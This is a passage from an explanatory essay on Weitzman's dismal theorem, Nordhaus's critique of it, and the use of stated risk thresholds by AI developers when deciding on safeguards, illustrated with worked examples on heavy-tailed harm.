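William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepts the mathematics but thinks the theorem rarely applies. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he objects first to the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. That assumption implies that society would spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive.

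He also shows that the theorem requires more than a heavy tail. In his simplified version, it holds only if people's aversion to risk, on a standard scale, exceeds the tail exponent plus one. He estimated exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5 from falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and from separate data on consumption. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to exceed 4, while Weitzman considers 2 plausible. But no global catastrophe occurred in those years, so the data provide little evidence of how bad one could be.

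Nordhaus adds that science can sometimes supply a limit. He argues from 400,000 years of ice-core data that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by no more than about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of answer, arguing that a limit removes the infinity but may still leave a very large number that depends on exactly where the limit lies.

In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) looked for heavy tails in three widely used climate models by running each one 100,000 times with different inputs. Two models had thin tails. The third had a tail exponent below 1 when the distant future carried enough weight. One of the thin-tailed models draws its inputs from ranges with fixed limits, so its thin tail is partly a result of its design. Anthoff and Tol also examined 2,786 published estimates of the damage from carbon emissions and could not rule out the theorem.

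For a developer, the most useful point in Nordhaus's reply is that the theorem leaves out policy. If an asteroid strike could be infinitely bad but nothing could prevent the worst strikes, those strikes should not affect what anyone does. The same reasoning applied to the safeguard that stopped only harms below 1,000 units.

He also proposes checking whether the best decision changes as rarer events are included. A city that sets building rules for the worst earthquake expected in 100 years can redo the analysis for a 1,000-year earthquake, then a 10,000-year one. If the best rule stops changing, the city can ignore anything rarer. A developer can do the same by raising the cap on harm. With an exponent of 0.7 and a 1 percent chance of danger, adding the safeguard is the best action at a cap of 1,000 units and at every higher cap, so the developer can act without settling which of those caps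 is right.

That check works well for a cheap and effective safeguard. It works less well for withholding a model, which gives up large benefits and where raising the cap may keep changing the answer. Nordhaus (2011) concludes in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that there is no universal rule for when to rely on cost-benefit analysis. A weaker claim than Weitzman's theorem is enough to challenge the rule of testing near thresholds. Even if the average harm is finite, nobody can locate a threshold that depends on an unknown cap.

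### Stated limits on risk

When a harm has no typical size to average, one option is to limit the probability of a harm of a given size. Koessler and colleagues call such limits risk thresholds and describe how other industries use them. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year.

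A limit on the chance of large harm gives a usable decision threshold even when the average harm is infinite. Suppose a developer may accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 1,000 or more units of harm. With an exponent of 0.7, a dangerous model without a safeguard has about a 4 percent chance of causing that much, so the developer can leave the safeguard off only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 0.25 percent. If that chance starts at 1 percent, a single clearance from the test with errors lowers it to 0.22 percent, which means the test can change the decision again.

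A limit on only one size of harm can be badly misleading, however. With an exponent of 2, even a model known to be dangerous would meet this limit, although the safeguard has the higher expected value once the chance of danger reaches 5 percent. With an exponent of 0.7, the model could meet the limit at 1,000 units and still have an alarming chance of causing a million. Regulators usually set limits for several sizes of harm and permit lower probabilities for larger harms.

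Weitzman criticised analysts who ignore any catastrophe below some small probability, because the cut-off is arbitrary. The same criticism applies to limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. That is a 100,000-fold difference, much larger than the 19-fold effect of the cap in the example. But a government can debate and publish a limit before anyone tests a model, whereas a cap may be hidden in a developer's calculations.

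A common limit would also let developers compare dangers, since thresholds for hacking and biology that each look reasonable may permit very different numbers of expected deaths. A stated limit, like a capability threshold fixed in advance, makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. A company can still produce a conveniently low risk estimate, which is one reason Koessler and colleagues want regulators to check the figures or require outside assessors.

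Their main reservation is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies use limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first state the acceptable risk, then trace how a capability could lead to harm and estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would still rely on capability tests, which are less uncertain than direct risk estimates. They also suggest that exceeding a limit could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more thorough tests, possibly with outside evaluators.
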